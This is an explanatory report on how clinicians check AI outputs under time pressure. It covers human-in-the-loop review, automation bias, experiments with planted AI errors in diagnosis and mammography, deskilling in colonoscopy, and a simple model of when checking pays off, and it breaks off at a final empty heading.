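# Checking AI outputs in time-pressed clinical work

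## What does it mean to keep a clinician in the loop?

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft notes and messages, answer clinical questions, flag patients who may be deteriorating and sort scans by urgency. They usually expect a clinician to check its output. This arrangement is commonly called "human in the loop", meaning that a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) describes the clinician's part as validating, refining or overriding what the algorithm recommends. It also concludes that clinicians and AI together do better than either alone, but it is a narrative review that pools no data, so this claim needs firmer support.

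Keeping a clinician in the loop changes their job from decision-maker to reviewer, according to the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The clinician accepts, rejects or revises a message or diagnosis that AI has produced, rather than starting from scratch, and so becomes the "final filter" for AI's mistakes. This protects patients only if clinicians review well and consistently, which AHRQ warns they don't always do. Patients still seem to count on this review. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that 56% of American adults would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could override them. Only 9% would want AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review.

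Here, "checking" an AI output means comparing it with independent evidence, such as the patient, the record, the image or the recording, before relying on it. Reading a draft and finding that it sounds right is a weaker safeguard, because a wrong sentence can read as smoothly as a correct one.

### How widely clinicians use these tools

In American surveys from 2026, most doctors use AI, but the reported share varies, largely because the questions differ. *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), from the American Medical Association (AMA), reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. A chart in the AMA's full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), labels the same 81% "any awareness or use". It combines 72% who have brought at least one AI tool into their practice with 9% who are unsure which tools their practice offers.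 The better figure for actual use is 72%, up from 48% in 2024.

*More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports smaller shares for individual tasks. According to the AMA, 39% of physicians use AI to summarize research and standards of care, 28% to document visits, charts or billing codes, 19% to draft replies to patients' messages and 17% to assist with diagnosis.

Later surveys found higher use. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reports that more than half of physicians in a November survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, said they use AI daily. In the West Health–Gallup survey of 1,007 clinicians that Thompson covers, 89% had used AI for work in the past year, but only 20% had received formal training in it. Half of the primary care doctors had used it to write clinical notes, and 45% had used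 it to record and transcribe appointments. These figures count anyone who has tried a tool for a task, whereas the AMA asked what physicians currently incorporate into practice, so the gap between 28% and 50% for notes comes partly from the wording and from who answered.

Usage logs avoid the problem of self-report. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 study of OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Its monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of queries concerned clinical decisions, mainly treatment and management, and 14% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are presumably least able to spot a wrong answer on their own. The study did not measure patient outcomes.

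Hospitals also run predictive models, which estimate a patient's risk of a future event. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used such models inside the electronic health record, according to the health department's technology-policy office (ASTP, 2025). The most common use was to predict inpatients' risks or how their conditions would progress. Fewer hospitals used generative AI, the kind that writes text, in their records. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 31.5% of hospitals used it and another 24.7% planned to adopt it within a year.

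### Four kinds of tool in one clinic visit

Checking depends most on what the clinician receives, which may be a draft to sign, advice to weigh, an alert to answer or a worklist that AI has reordered. One ordinary visit can include all four. In an invented example, a 68-year-old woman sees her family doctor about a cough and a fever, and the doctor has fifteen minutes. An AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, is running on the doctor's phone.

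A nurse enters a patient's temperature and pulse, and a warning appears that the patient is at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The warning comes from clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice, warnings or risk estimates. The doctor can clear it in a second or two by picking a reason from a menu, without any evidence. To check it, the doctor has to take the pulse again, watch the patient breathe and see whether she is confused. The patient had climbed two flights of stairs just before the nurse measured her pulse, and it has since settled.

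A doctor suspects a chest infection and asks a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that produces text, which antibiotic to use. The LLM recommends amoxicillin, a form of penicillin. To check that advice, the doctor has to open the guideline behind it and then ask whether it fits this patient, whose record contains an old scanned letter about a reaction to penicillin that the LLM was never given. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from hospital discharge. An algorithm may find a patient fit to go home with physical therapy, although the patient cannot walk on level ground and lives up several flights of stairs. The recommendation can be sound given the data the algorithm has and still be wrong, and only someone who looks beyond those data will find out.

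Next the doctor orders a chest X-ray. In the radiology department, software scores each incoming image and moves the suspicious ones to the top of the queue. This patient's image gets a low score and drops from sixth place to thirty-first. Nobody approved the new order, and the patient is already waiting longer, even though a radiologist will eventually read the image and so appears to be in the loop. To check the reordering, someone would have to read images from the bottom of the queue without relying on the score.

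After a patient leaves, the AI scribe's draft note includes "no blood in sputum", although she had mentioned seeing a streak of blood on one morning. The doctor can sign the note with a click, or replay that part of the recording and correct it. Without the recording or the patient, the doctor can only check the note against memory, which gets worse with every patient seen before signing.

### Before the output takes effect, or after

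Human review can come at different points, and the differences are easy to lose when every arrangement goes by the same name.

When approval is required before an output takes effect, the scribe's draft stays out of the record until the doctor signs it, so an error can be caught before it reaches anyone. But the doctor must review every output, including the many that are correct, and has already seen the AI's answer when judging it. Approval can also become a formality. Janhonen and colleagues distinguish decision support from "decision substitution", in which the algorithm in effect decides and the clinician adopts the result. They argue that this happens whenever a recommendation combines so many factors so opaquely that no one could assess them in a reasonable clinical time. Vendors may sell such a tool as support while clinicians under pressure to see more patients use it as a substitute.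 The signature is then poor evidence that anyone checked the output, whatever its legal meaning.

AI can instead act as a second reader after the clinician has decided. The radiologist records an opinion on the X-ray, the software analyses the same image, and a disagreement sends the radiologist back for another look. The AI can't influence the first opinion, but the radiologist saves no time on the first reading, and if both miss a shadow, nothing prompts another look. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) note in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that AI advice may be superfluous if it appears after a clinician has already entered an order.

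Auditing means reviewing outputs after they have taken effect, for instance by comparing a month of X-rays the AI scored low with the radiologists' eventual reports. It doesn't lengthen visits and can reveal patterns that no single case would show, but it comes too late to help a patient whose scan was delayed. The closest national figures are for predictive models. Healthcare Dive reports that 79% of hospitals using them did some evaluation or monitoring after launch in 2024, and ASTP reports that fewer did so for all or most of their models.

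Strictly speaking, a human is in the loop only if they approve the tool's output. But there is no natural point at which to approve a reordered worklist unless someone sorts the queue again by hand, which would defeat the tool's purpose. Audit may be a more realistic safeguard for such tools.

### Automation bias

The main worry about this reviewing is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Following a wrong output is an error of commission, which the doctor in the example would make by prescribing amoxicillin despite the penicillin letter in the record. An error of omission is a failure to act because no prompt appeared. For example, the X-ray software might mark nothing on the patient's image, and the radiologist might then miss a small shadow they would have noticed without AI.

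When clinicians review AI outputs by approving them, errors of omission are harder to catch than wrong recommendations. A clinician can question a wrong recommendation because it is on the screen. If a warning is missing, the clinician has nothing to accept or reject and can catch the error only by redoing some of the original work.

AHRQ links automation bias to time pressure and high workload, which are also the conditions that lead hospitals to buy the tools. It also describes a related problem, automation complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly, especially when it is highly reliable. Users of a tool that rarely fails get little practice in catching its failures. Clinicians may not notice these problems in themselves. In a 2023 trial that Janhonen and colleagues describe, the clinicians interviewed denied that the AI had misled them, although some of their errors suggested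 otherwise.

### Why agreement does not measure appropriate reliance

Rejecting good advice also harms patients. The goal is therefore appropriate reliance, which means following AI outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. How often clinicians agree with the AI is a poor measure of this, as a small calculation shows.

For example, three doctors might each review 100 outputs from a tool, 90 of them correct. Dr Ahmed accepts everything, so he agrees with the tool 100% of the time and catches none of its ten errors. Dr Berg relies on the tool perfectly, accepting the 90 correct outputs and rejecting the ten wrong ones, and so agrees with it 90% of the time. Dr Costa also agrees 90% of the time, but she accepts 80 correct outputs and all ten wrong ones, and rejects ten correct ones. She does worse than Dr Ahmed, because she misses the same errors and also rejects correct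 outputs. Distinguishing Dr Berg from Dr Costa requires two rates, the share of correct outputs each doctor accepts and the share of wrong outputs each rejects. Measuring either rate requires someone to establish the right answers independently.

Even those two rates may not capture much of what happens in a clinic. Sivaraman and colleagues make this argument, criticizing their own field for judging clinical AI by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's task (which they call the "TRAP"). In a typical laboratory study, a clinician reviews a case, sometimes gives an initial opinion, then sees an AI prediction and makes a decision, which researchers often score as acceptance or rejection. But in real use, a clinician may adopt one part of a treatment recommendation and ignore the rest, depending on how urgent the case is, and a scribe's note can need three words changed out of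 three hundred.

Laboratory studies also tend to leave out the rest of the clinician's job. Researchers may ask whether a wrong AI diagnosis misled the clinician, and record a harm if it did. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that on the ward, the same wrong diagnosis might prompt a further test or an early follow-up appointment that leaves the patient better off. Tools can also be useful beyond the decision itself, for example when a clinician uses an AI explanation to justify a choice to a colleague. Findings may not carry over when a tool's role changes, as when clinicians in a study consult a model as they would a colleague, but in practice receive its output as a bedside alert.

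This position paper draws on earlier studies and reports no new experiment. It gives good reasons to distrust a single reliance score but doesn't show how far off any particular score is, or in which direction. Laboratory studies could overstate harm by leaving out the later tests that would correct a mistake. They could just as easily understate it, since volunteers reading cases in a quiet room don't face the time pressure of waiting patients. The paper suggests keeping measures of reliance where they fit, but using them within realistic work. In radiology, for instance, it suggests asking for a written diagnosis, as for a real patient, instead of a yes or no to the AI's finding. For a narrow question with a known answer, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, the simpler measures still seem informative.

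### What a smoother tool removes

Developers and hospitals have good reason to build AI tools into existing software and routines so that using them takes few extra steps, clicks or pauses. This is called seamless integration. It reduces friction, which is any step, delay or interruption that a tool adds to the work, whether intended or not. Removing steps saves time and raises use, but it may also remove the moment at which a clinician would notice an error.

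A doctor who types the note has to go back over the conversation, and may well remember the streak of blood while doing so. An AI scribe supplies a finished draft, which removes that chance to catch an error. People also tend to retain information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. AHRQ raises the possibility that clinicians who rely on AI scribes will recall less about their patients. If so, they will have a weaker memory to check the draft against.

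Many steps in using an AI tool don't check its output. Logging in to a separate program to reach the AI's answer takes time, but it doesn't involve comparing that answer with the patient or the record. Adding a step also doesn't guarantee that anyone will look more carefully. Janhonen and colleagues warn that clinicians can experience verification tasks as needless "rubber stamping", which adds to their fatigue, much as a stream of unhelpful alerts does. A box marked "I have reviewed this note" adds a step, but clinicians can tick it without showing that they checked anything.

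Some designs save time and make checking easier by linking the output to its evidence. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations, describes a service that draws its answers from curated sources and cites them explicitly. A doctor who doubts an answer can open the source instead of searching for it, so a check that might have waited until evening can be done during the visit. An AI scribe could similarly link each sentence of its draft to the matching seconds of the recording. The doctor could then check "no blood in sputum" in less time than it takes to retype the sentence.

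A link like this lets the doctor check only the evidence it leads to. The citation for the antibiotic advice would let the doctor confirm that the guideline recommends amoxicillin for a chest infection. To learn about the penicillin reaction, the doctor would still have to open the scanned letter or ask the patient.

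## How often do clinicians catch wrong AI advice, and does expertise help?

Researchers usually test how well clinicians check AI advice by planting errors in it, so that they know which advice is wrong. In some of these experiments, clinicians followed the wrong advice more often than they rejected it. Specialist experience makes this less common but does not eliminate it. Whether training in AI helps is still largely unknown, because every participant in the main trial received that training.

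### Planted errors in a chatbot's diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test of an LLM, which Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

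Three physicians then graded the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

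These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the flawed group received sound advice on three of its six cases. If physicians did as well on those three as the comparison group did, their average on the other three must have been about 62%, some 23 points lower. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice and so could hardly have been misled by it. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes new research for doctors.

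Physicians in the trial did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but nobody worked without AI, so we can't tell from the trial whether wrong advice is worse than no AI at all. Unaided physicians might have scored 80% on these cases, which would mean the flawed tool did harm. But they might also have scored 70%, and then even a chatbot that was wrong half the time would have helped them slightly.

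An earlier trial included physicians without AI, but it had no planted errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex cases. The median score was 74% for physicians using only conventional resources and 76% for those who could also use GPT-4, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These scores can't replace the missing group in Pakistan because the cases and physicians were different. But they point to the opposite failure, in which doctors have good advice available and gain almost nothing from it. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test either explanation.

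### Wrong suggestions in breast imaging

The best-known figures on automation bias in medicine are older and come from mammography. In *Automation bias in mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, the standard grading of how suspicious a breast finding is. For each mammogram, they saw a category that the researchers had chosen but that they believed a new AI product had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%.

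Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ran a related experiment with 20 radiology residents, doctors still training as specialists. An LLM wrote 15 fictional breast cases, and two radiologists reviewed and corrected them. Each case included a sentence giving the AI's estimate of cancer risk. In one version of the case the estimate was sound, and in the other it was off by at least 33 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case. The residents assigned a BI-RADS category and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

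| Readers | What they decided | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | BI-RADS category | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | BI-RADS category | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | BI-RADS category | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Residents in years 1–3 (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | Next step | 77.3% | 45.3% |
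| Residents in years 4–5 (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | Next step | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The three groups of radiologists were within three points of each other in accuracy when the suggestions were right, and differed widely only when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital that measured its radiologists' accuracy while a tool was working well would therefore learn little about who could catch the tool's errors. The radiologists also misread about a fifth of the mammograms for which the suggestion was correct, so they were rejecting some good advice.

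Neither experiment shows how often this happens in practice. The mammogram readings in the 2023 study had no consequences for patients, and as Sánchez points out, the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of tools in clinical use. The effect of this higher error rate is unclear. Frequent errors produce more mistakes in total, but they also give readers more reason to distrust the tool. A tool that is almost always right might be more likely to mislead people when it is wrong.

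The residents read descriptions rather than images, so someone else had already spotted the abnormality. They answered an online form unsupervised, and could have taken as long as they liked or looked things up.

The most worrying result in the residents' study was for malignant cases. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 23 of 25 answers (92%) when the AI's estimate was right, and in 12 of 25 (48%) when it was wrong. The samples are too small for the percentages to be precise, but a drop that large is hard to dismiss.

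When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but residents judged the finding correctly and picked the right BI-RADS category, 19.4% still chose a next step that followed the AI. These residents had in a sense checked the estimate, since they had compared it with the description and reached a different view, but they did not act on that view. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that trainees may rely on the risk estimate for reassurance when they have to commit to a plan.

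### Errors that clinicians would have made anyway

A clinician who gives the same wrong answer as an AI tool may have copied it, or may have made the mistake independently because the case was misleading. To measure the tool's influence, researchers need to know how often clinicians make the same mistake without seeing its answer.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with LLM-simulated patients, using cases the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. In 140 consultations, a diagnostic tool listened and showed the doctor possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, the tool still produced diagnoses, but the doctor could not see them.

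The tool's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and their first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of them (57%). It was also wrong in 47 of the consultations where they couldn't see it, and their first diagnosis matched it in 19 (40%). Many of the matches would therefore probably have happened even if doctors hadn't seen the suggestion. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, but its confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 36.8, so the display may have made no difference.

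The published counts allow another comparison, which the study does not make. When the tool's main suggestion was right, doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 73 of 89 consultations with the display (82%) and 47 of 73 without it (64%). Seeing the suggestion seems to have raised agreement by about 17 points whether it was right or wrong. If that pattern is real, the doctors agreed with the tool more often without distinguishing its good advice from its bad. However, these are raw counts from 13 doctors, and a larger sample could easily give a different result.

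After adjustment, the doctors still included the correct diagnosis among their top three more often with the tool (74.6% of consultations) than without it (62.3%). The tool was right more often than it was wrong, so tending to follow its advice helped on balance. The increase in correct first diagnoses, from 47.8% to 57.0%, could have been due to chance. The study probably exaggerates the benefit in ordinary practice, because the doctors without the tool were not allowed to look anything up or ask a colleague. At least one of the study's authors is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the tool.

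Two other experiments with an unaided comparison found clearer harm. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. They made more errors of omission when the AI failed to mark a cancer, with a median detection rate of 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI recommendations greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect ones reduced their accuracy below what they achieved alone.

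An AI tool can make clinicians worse on the cases it gets wrong and still make them better overall. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also covers, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for readers without it. Cancers found between screening rounds, which would include many that readers had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). Any harm from cancers the AI missed was therefore too small to show up in the overall results. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused trouble) or deaths from breast cancer.

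Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled either as AI output or as a human expert's opinion. The advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Automation bias may therefore partly be the ordinary habit of trusting advice when one is unsure. If so, a second opinion from a colleague carries some of the same risk.

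### A trial that found no copying

All the experiments on wrong advice so far took place outside real care. The best contrasting example from working clinics is a Chinese trial of PreA, an LLM chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Tao, Zhou and colleagues tested it with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, 2026).

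Tao and colleagues found no sign that specialists were adopting the chatbot's assessments, even in a setting where one would most expect automation bias. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on the chatbot's report, and their consultations with patients who had used it alone lasted 3.1 minutes, compared with 4.4 minutes for patients who hadn't used it. Tao and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell whether a specialist's note came from a visit with a chatbot report (576 notes) or one without (300 notes). It did about as well as guessing, with an F1 score (a combined measure of how many notes it identified and how often it was right) of 0.57 and a P value of 0.81. They call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content". The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes did not differ significantly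 either.

That seems too strong, given what the test could have detected. It could have picked up a consistent change in how specialists wrote or how much they ordered. But specialists saw the report on the patient's phone, which the researchers arranged to stop them from copying its text into their notes. If a specialist read "gastritis" on the phone and typed it into the record, the note would look like any other note about gastritis. Counting diagnoses wouldn't reveal this either, because a wrong diagnosis counts the same as a right one.

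The researchers also planted no errors and, when comparing the groups, did not assess whether the specialists' diagnoses were right. If the chatbot was usually correct, specialists could have adopted all its diagnoses and still written much the same notes as their colleagues. In a separate analysis, the chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6%. In the rest, the specialist had recorded no diagnosis to compare. The two therefore agreed in more than nine out of ten cases where a comparison was possible. This could be because the chatbot was accurate, because the specialists followed it, or both.

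The Madrid design could have distinguished between these explanations. If the PreA chatbot had also interviewed the comparison patients, with its reports hidden from the specialists, the researchers could have identified the wrong reports and checked whether specialists made the same mistakes more often after reading them. The PreA trial is good evidence that specialists didn't copy the chatbot's reports wholesale, but weak evidence about whether they caught its errors.

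### What specialist experience protects against

Experience helps most when the AI is wrong about something the clinician knows well and can see. In the 2023 mammography study, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to get the category right despite a wrong suggestion. Among the residents, those in their fourth or fifth year had about 90% lower odds of following a wrong estimate. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also describe a study of brain scans in which AI marked aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) that weren't there. The false marks made all readers more suspicious, but highly experienced neuroradiologists acted on them less often than inexperienced radiologists.

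Part of the reason seems to be that experienced clinicians notice when advice is bad. The residents rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. For wrong estimates, the median rating was 1 among senior residents and 3 among junior residents. The juniors weren't fully convinced, but they lacked a firm enough view of their own to overrule the AI. All of the seniors had completed a specialized breast-imaging rotation, so the study can't separate the effect of that rotation from the effect of their extra years.

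Wrong advice barely hurt senior residents' performance, yet very experienced radiologists in the earlier study got fewer than half of such cases right. This difference probably has more to do with the tasks than the people. The residents read written descriptions of the findings, and the wrong estimates were far off. The radiologists had to judge real images, where neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart, and they had already learned to trust the tool after ten correct suggestions. Liu and colleagues note that clinicians defer more to AI as its output gets harder to verify. If so, expertise protects clinicians only to the extent that they can judge the case independently.

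Ease of checking may also explain why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez proposes that a radiologist can easily check a mark on a scan by looking at the marked spot, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He presents this as a hypothesis that no trial has tested. It fits the invented case of the patient with the cough. Her doctor had to go through her history to judge the antibiotic advice, so the advice saved little work.

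The clinicians who gain most from AI advice may also be the least able to catch its mistakes. In the Madrid study, the quarter of doctors who did worst without the tool improved by about 35 percentage points with it, while the best quarter showed no clear change. On the easiest cases, doctors did about 8 points worse with the tool than without it. Cusacovich and colleagues warn against relying on these subgroup results, because they ranked doctors and cases by the same unaided scores they used to measure improvement. A doctor who was merely unlucky in the unaided consultations would be placed in the bottom group and then appear to improve. Still, the results point in the same direction as the imaging studies, which suggests that a hospital can't count on the junior staff who benefit most from AI advice to catch its mistakes.

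Dusunceli Atman and colleagues note that senior clinicians can be overconfident and dismiss a correct alert because it conflicts with an impression they have already formed. Expertise is also narrow. A cardiologist with 20 years' practice who asks OpenEvidence about another specialty may be closer to a junior resident than to an expert.

Individual clinicians can't detect some faults, however expert they are. Hundreds of US hospitals ran the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk predictor built into a widely used electronic record, before independent researchers evaluated it. According to Sánchez, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so even an excellent doctor has no good way to notice that failure rate from the bedside.

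AI advice can also make doctors more confident without their checking it or looking at any new evidence. In a study by Cîrlig and colleagues (2026), summarized by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, ten radiology residents read mammograms alone and then again with AI. The AI changed their final category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, mostly upwards. When their confidence changed but the category didn't, the residents gave trust in the AI as the reason 83.4% of the time, rather than a second look at the finding.

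### What AI training protects against

The trial in Pakistan shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians who have had 20 hours of AI training. It can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained physicians. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either error-free or flawed advice. If flawed advice lowered scores by 25 points among untrained physicians but only 14 among trained ones, the training would have prevented a good part of the harm, whereas a 14-point drop in both groups would mean it had prevented none.

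The participating physicians had just spent 20 hours learning about AI, yet they still followed planted errors. Most clinicians in the West Health–Gallup survey had received no formal training in AI, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

A course can plausibly teach that LLMs sound equally fluent when they are right and when they are wrong, that they have only the information the user gives them, and that a cited source is worth opening. These lessons give a doctor reasons for general suspicion, but identifying which of six recommendations is wrong takes medical knowledge and a look at the evidence. A doctor who was equally suspicious of all six would not be relying on the AI appropriately.

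Training may do more to help doctors benefit from good advice than to help them catch bad advice. Cusacovich and colleagues cite recent randomized trials suggesting that physicians gain more from LLMs when they have had AI training or follow a structured method for using them. But trained doctors may also consult a chatbot more often and trust it more, so better average performance doesn't guarantee that they catch more errors. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested adding warning cues for 72 physicians who had already had AI training.

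### Does using AI weaken the skill needed to check it?

If clinicians need unaided skill to catch AI's mistakes, losing that skill, which researchers call deskilling, would weaken every later check. The best evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. Clinics routinely record how often each doctor finds growths, and doctors can do the procedure with the AI on or off.

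In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied only colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

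Nobody randomly assigned doctors or patients in this study, so something other than AI might have caused the drop. Sánchez lists changes over time, seasonal variation and a different mix of patients as other possible causes. The mix of patients seems a particular concern, because the patients examined without AI once the centres had it may have differed from those examined before it arrived. The drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the same technology, also advises caution in interpreting it.

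A Norwegian trial designed to test for such a loss found none. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. The six experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

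The Norwegian trial is the better test of the two because the researchers planned the phases in advance, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a decline from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm. In an earlier randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, AI's benefit was concentrated in growths under 10 mm, including the very smallest, so the Norwegian trial could have missed a loss of skill at spotting tiny growths. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did no better with AI than without it. Perhaps they never came to depend on it, so its removal didn't affect their performance.

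The seven less experienced endoscopists found polyps in 31.9% of procedures before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors, the last figure was no better than the first. The tool improved their results while it was on, but they learned little from it. This finding is less certain than the one for their senior colleagues, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite, that endoscopists who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six people.

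The main concern for trainees is that they will never acquire a skill, rather than that they will lose it. Liu and colleagues call this "never-skilling". In their example, a student asks an LLM for the possible causes of sudden breathlessness and so never learns to tell a heart problem from a lung problem. The very experienced radiologists who best resisted wrong suggestions in the 2023 study had presumably learned to read mammograms mostly without AI. None of these studies tested whether specialists who train with AI from the start will resist its mistakes equally well.

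## How do limited time and interest affect checking?

A specialist who could spot a wrong output in seconds still has to decide to check for one. That decision depends on the clinician's time and interest. Interest here means willingness to question the tool, not the ability to judge its output.

### When a check is worth its time

A check takes time whether or not it finds anything, so clinicians have reason to skip some. In a simple model, a check is worth its time when

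chance of error × chance the check finds it × harm avoided > cost of the check

To decide whether a check is worthwhile, a hospital has to measure the harm prevented and the time spent in the same unit, such as minutes of staff time. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of a tool's outputs are wrong, that a check finds 60% of the errors, and that the hospital would spend 100 minutes of staff time to prevent the harm from one error. The average check is then worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 minutes, so a check is worthwhile only if it takes less than that. If the tool improves until only 1% of its outputs are wrong, a check is worth just 36 seconds. But if an error could kill a patient, and preventing it is worth 10,000 minutes, a check of up to an hour is worthwhile even with the better tool.

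Each minute is more valuable when other patients are waiting, and a hurried check is less likely to find an error. *The PERFORM Study* gives an idea of how much less likely. Residents answering questions about obstetrics and gynaecology scenarios were right 73.2% of the time without a time limit and 49.6% with one. The timed questions were somewhat harder, and adjusting for that raised the second figure to 56.5%. The residents weren't checking an AI's answers, but both tasks draw on much the same knowledge.

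A second formula gives the number of errors that reach patients:

errors that get through = errors made × (1 − share of outputs checked × share of checked errors caught)

The table compares two tools, again with invented figures. Clinicians check half of the less reliable tool's outputs but only a tenth of the more reliable tool's.

| Per 100 outputs | Less reliable tool | More reliable tool |
|---|---|---|
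| Wrong outputs | 5 | 1 |
| Share of outputs checked | 50% | 10% |
| Share of checked errors caught | 60% | 60% |
| Errors that get through | 3.5 | 0.94 |
| Share of errors that get through | 70% | 94% |

Patients are safer with the more reliable tool, because fewer errors get through in total. But a larger share of its errors gets through, so the clinicians' review adds almost nothing to the tool's own accuracy. This becomes a problem if the tool gets worse, perhaps after a software update or a change in the mix of patients. If its errors rose to 5 in 100 while clinicians still checked a tenth of its outputs, 4.7 errors would get through, more than with the tool that was less reliable from the start.

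The formula assumes that clinicians choose which outputs to check at random. They will do better than it predicts if they can tell which outputs are likely to be wrong, and worse if they check only what looks odd and the errors look normal.

### Competing tasks and the effort of finding evidence

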